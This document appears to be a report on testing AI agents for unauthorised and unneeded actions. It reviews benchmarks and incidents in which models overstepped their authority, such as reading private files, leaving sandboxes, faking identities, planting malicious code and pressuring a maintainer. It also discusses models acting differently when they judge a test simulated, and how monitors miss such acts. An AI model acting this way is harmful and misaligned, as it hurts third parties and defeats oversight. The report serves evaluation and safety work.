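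An average over the four versions would be misleading. An agent that ignored the policy and sent one test email whenever the settings didn't help could score 75%, even though it always sent the email in the version where the policy forbids it. The tester should report each version separately, or count a task as passed only if the agent gets all four versions right. The second standard is demanding, since an agent that handles each version correctly 90% of the time would pass all four only 66% of the time if its mistakes are independent.

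### What existing benchmarks cover

Of the many tests of unneeded and unauthorised actions published in 2025 and 2026, several found that agents overstep even when they don't need to. The benchmark by Zhang, Li and colleagues has 286 tasks, all of which the agent can complete within its authority. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. In one task, the user asked for the current quarter's target figure, which was supposed to be in the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed the computer's running programs, searched folders outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps before finishing. It damaged nothing, so a test that checked only for damage would have missed the problem.

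Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference (19.1% compared with 19.3%). Agents that asked the user something before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model and the type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, so they may just have been more careful in the runs where they asked.

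*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 office tasks, and in 45 of them the correct step is to ask the user. In one, a user wants to forward a colleague's email, but two emails match the description. The models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous, yet they changed something without asking in 38.8% of runs on these 45 tasks. Across all 201 tasks, the rate of unauthorised changes was 15.2%, ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. A fixed program scores the runs by replaying each change, so no model has to judge the result. But the program ignores reading, so an agent could search every mailbox in the company and still get a perfect score.

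*OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures that kind of excess. Its 720 requests concern private data such as bank accounts and medical appointments, and each has a smallest set of tool calls that would answer it. A request for a current-account balance needs one call, but an agent may also fetch the transaction history and card details. All seven models fetched more than necessary, averaging about 0.7 extra calls per request. Vague wording made this much worse. *OverAct* weights each extra call by the number of kinds of personal data it exposes, which is a simple form of harm-weighted footprint.

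Zhang, Wan and colleagues suggest that agents behave as if leaving out a needed call were worse than making a needless one. If an agent treats an omission as *r* times as bad, it should make any call whose chance of being needed is above 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 9, it would make a call that had only an 11% chance of being needed. The researchers offer this as a way to organise their results and don't claim that models calculate it.

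Other tests look at whether an agent makes the right number of calls. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), four of seven models made redundant tool calls and performed worse. In *COMPASS* (2025), a travel-planning benchmark, too little searching was one of the main reasons agents missed the best plan. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) also reports too little exploration, and attributes it to agents being built to finish tasks in as few steps as possible. The tests in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) can detect both errors because they include tasks that need a tool and tasks that don't. A simple classifier reading a model's internal activity predicted whether a tool was necessary better than the model's written reasoning did. Steering the models with this signal reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%.

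Fewer benchmarks cover failure. Cheng and colleagues ran several models on the original tasks, then made the tasks impossible by removing the tools that every successful run had used. People who checked a sample of the 1,036 resulting tasks agreed that about 94% were impossible. Although instructed to judge whether each task was feasible and stop if it wasn't, the nine models wrongly continued in between 23.5% and 73.9% of cases. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes what agents may do next, such as inventing a button that isn't on the screen or claiming success too early.

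Existing benchmarks give the least coverage to tests where probing is forbidden. Some tasks in *V³AST-Bench* have no authorised way to finish, so the right outcome is to stop. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, completed 92.0% of the harmless versions of the tasks but caused harm on 20.9% of the risky ones that counted. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) puts agents in 40 situations where the honest result may fall short of a target and they could reach it by breaking a rule. Each situation has one version that orders the agent to reach the target and another that only makes success attractive, which separates obedience from the agent's own initiative. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gives examples from long computer tasks, including one agent that met an unexpected prompt, repeatedly shut down the office program and ignored its warnings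 about recovering documents.

| Benchmark | Nearest version | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wan and colleagues | Readable | Whether the agent uses the data correctly |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Readable and permitted probe | Tasks with no permitted way to finish |
| Sun and colleagues | Readable and permitted probe | Harm to other people |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Permitted probe, in the form of a question | Excessive reading |
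| Feng and colleagues | Permitted probe and some forbidden probe | Needless probes that do none of the listed harms |
| *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* | Forbidden probe | Tasks that are mainly about finding a fact |
| Cheng and colleagues | No answer | The temptation to break a rule |

None of these benchmarks tests all four versions of the same task. A developer can combine several benchmarks, but their tasks, models and scoring differ, so a difference in rates between two of them may not show how the agent's behaviour changes when reading fails.

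### Anthropic's replications

The lack of a forbidden-probe test had consequences at Anthropic, whose models attacked real systems during security exercises. Before the attacks, the company had never tested them on an exercise with mixed signs of realism and no intended solution in scope. It has since built one and made it part of its testing before each release. This is the simulated exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. An AI auditor runs it on a simulated internet, and a run counts as severely harmful if the model fakes an identity, plants malicious software, deceives a person or breaks into someone else's system.

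Anthropic also built programming, data and operations tasks that an agent can't finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it works in. These are closer to ordinary work, and they produce a different ranking from the 150 runs of the security exercise:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
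| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5.1 looks much safer than Sonnet 4.6 on the sandbox tasks, but a developer who ran only the security exercise would think Sonnet 4.6 slightly safer. Mythos 5 does badly on both tests, so the concern about it is better supported than any fine ranking of the other models.

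A third scenario imitated parts of an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's released models repeated the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. Including a model that is expected to fail is good practice, because a test that every model passes might be unable to detect the behaviour.

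Mythos 5's 82% in the security exercise is probably higher than a fixed set of tasks would produce, because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic also doesn't know how often ordinary users give its models impossible tasks or unclear permission.

### When the model says it is in a test

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only in runs where they had correctly said that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 said that the whole environment was simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but argued that the people it met were bots or actors.

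This makes the rates hard to apply to real use, because they combine how often a model thinks it is in a simulation with what it does when it thinks so. Suppose a model calls its surroundings simulated in 60% of test runs, does harm in half of those, and never does harm otherwise. Its rate of harm in the test is 30%. Its rate in real use depends on how often it mistakes real systems for simulations, and would be 1% if it did so 2% of the time but 20% if it did so 40% of the time.

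In the original incidents, models repeatedly described the real internet as simulated, so it is plausible that a model would mistake a real system for a simulation. However, the auditor's simulation may contain giveaways that a real system wouldn't, such as messages from supposed humans that read like AI writing. Anthropic considers harmful actions less worrying when the model has good reason to think nobody can be hurt. That is reasonable, but a model that relaxes its standards in simulations is safe only if it can reliably recognise them.

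A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also lower the rate. Many researchers worry that a model will behave well because it has noticed the test, which would make the test understate the danger. A tester can't assume that awareness always raises the rate or always lowers it.

A tester also cannot rely on counting how often a model mentions being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats such counts as a lower bound, since a model may be aware of a test without writing it down. Asking directly creates another problem. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers added a sentence telling models to say whether they were in a test or in real use. The models sometimes took this sentence as a sign of a test, so their answers were little evidence of what they had assumed without it.

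A tester can report the rate of forbidden probes separately for runs in which the model called its surroundings simulated, called them real or never raised the question. The tester can also vary the realism of otherwise identical tasks. If forbidden probes become much rarer as the details get more convincing, the highest rate probably overstates the danger in deployment. If the rate stays the same, the model's talk of simulations may not drive its behaviour.

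### Keeping the test off the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* shows why it is a bad idea to make a test realistic by using real systems. In July 2026 the institute ran a set of security exercises 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do.

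In 10 of the 122 attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and invented identities to pressure the project's human maintainer, who refused the code. The actions began on 25 July, but the institute didn't notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then stopped every run within an hour.

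Some of the exercises had faulty prompts that led the agent to wrongly believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. The institute had accidentally built something like the forbidden-probe version. But agents also went beyond that scope in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

Willison (2026) was surprised that the institute had used no network isolation, and thought the attacks were entirely predictable given that the filters were off too. The institute says it allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and because earlier models hadn't made the risk seem unacceptable. It admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It now plans to require testers to justify internet access, set finer controls on what agents can reach, and use monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

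Tests of information gathering need the open internet even less, because the tester knows in advance which pages and mailboxes the task requires. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that national AI institutes used only simulated tools when they tested agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes accepted some loss of realism to avoid unexpected effects on the real world. For the complaints address, the tester could write the settings page, the policy and the reply, and record every email without delivering any. A forbidden-probe test on a live system would be especially hard to defend, because the tester would be inviting the agent to do something already known to be harmful.

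Open access can spoil the results as well. One of the institute's agents posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so those runs were no longer independent.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent makes no forbidden probes in 300 runs. If its true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰:

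| True rate of forbidden probes | Chance of seeing none in 300 runs | Expected cases in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 20,000 |

Statisticians usually rule out a rate only if the observed results would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at that rate. By that standard, 300 runs without a forbidden probe still allow a true rate of about 1%, or 10,000 forbidden probes in a million runs. In general, *n* clean runs rule out rates above about 3/*n*, so a tester would need about 300,000 clean runs to show that an agent makes a forbidden probe less than once in 100,000 runs.

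In the UK institute's exercise, the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned actions in 44 combined attempts. Even if all five behave alike, that record is compatible with unsanctioned actions in almost 7% of attempts.

The bound is often weaker still, because the runs may not be independent and the detector may miss some forbidden probes. If a tester repeats 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent always does the same thing on the same task, the 300 runs provide only as much evidence as 30, and the bound rises to about 10%. *Task Success Is Not Enough* accounts for this by calculating uncertainty with its 47 task templates, rather than its 2,211 runs, as the unit. If the detector catches only 80% of forbidden probes, the bound after 300 clean runs is about 1.25%.

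A tester can learn much more from the same number of runs by choosing tasks in which only a forbidden probe would reveal the answer. Suppose one real task in 1,000 is like this, and the agent makes the forbidden probe in 10% of them, or once in 10,000 tasks overall. A sample of 300 ordinary tasks has only a 3% chance of containing a forbidden probe, while 300 runs of the chosen tasks would contain about 30. To predict how many forbidden probes will occur in use, the developer also has to know how common such tasks are, and can learn that only from records of real use.

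### Checking agents in use

Anthropic has searched such records on a large scale, though most came from its own tests and training. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August, while gathering material for outside investigators. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The wider scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

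Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but it is a weak check on the method. A scan that missed a quarter of all incidents would still have a 32% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan. A stronger check would be to have someone else hide a few hundred invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and count how many the scan finds.

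False alarms limit such scans too. If the reviewing model wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have to read 920 harmless ones. A lower threshold would catch more real incidents, but reviewers might then have too many transcripts to read any of them closely.

A live monitor can stop harm that a scan would find only afterwards. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch attempts like those in the incidents. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards did less well. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated, though it did much better without that reasoning. But it would probably have missed the harm by the internal research model if that model hadn't described it in its reasoning. Because hiding the reasoning would help in one case and hurt in the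 other, a developer can run one monitor that sees the reasoning and another that doesn't, and investigate when either raises an alarm.

All these checks depend on the developer to run them and publish the results. Outsiders can check some of the same behaviour by examining the systems and code it affects. Transluce found agents' attacks on public websites by searching public archives, and in the UK institute's incident a member of the public became suspicious of the malicious code and tested it in an isolated environment. Outsiders see only the probes that reach a system whose records they can read, so they can't estimate how often an agent probes, but they can show that a developer's count is too low.
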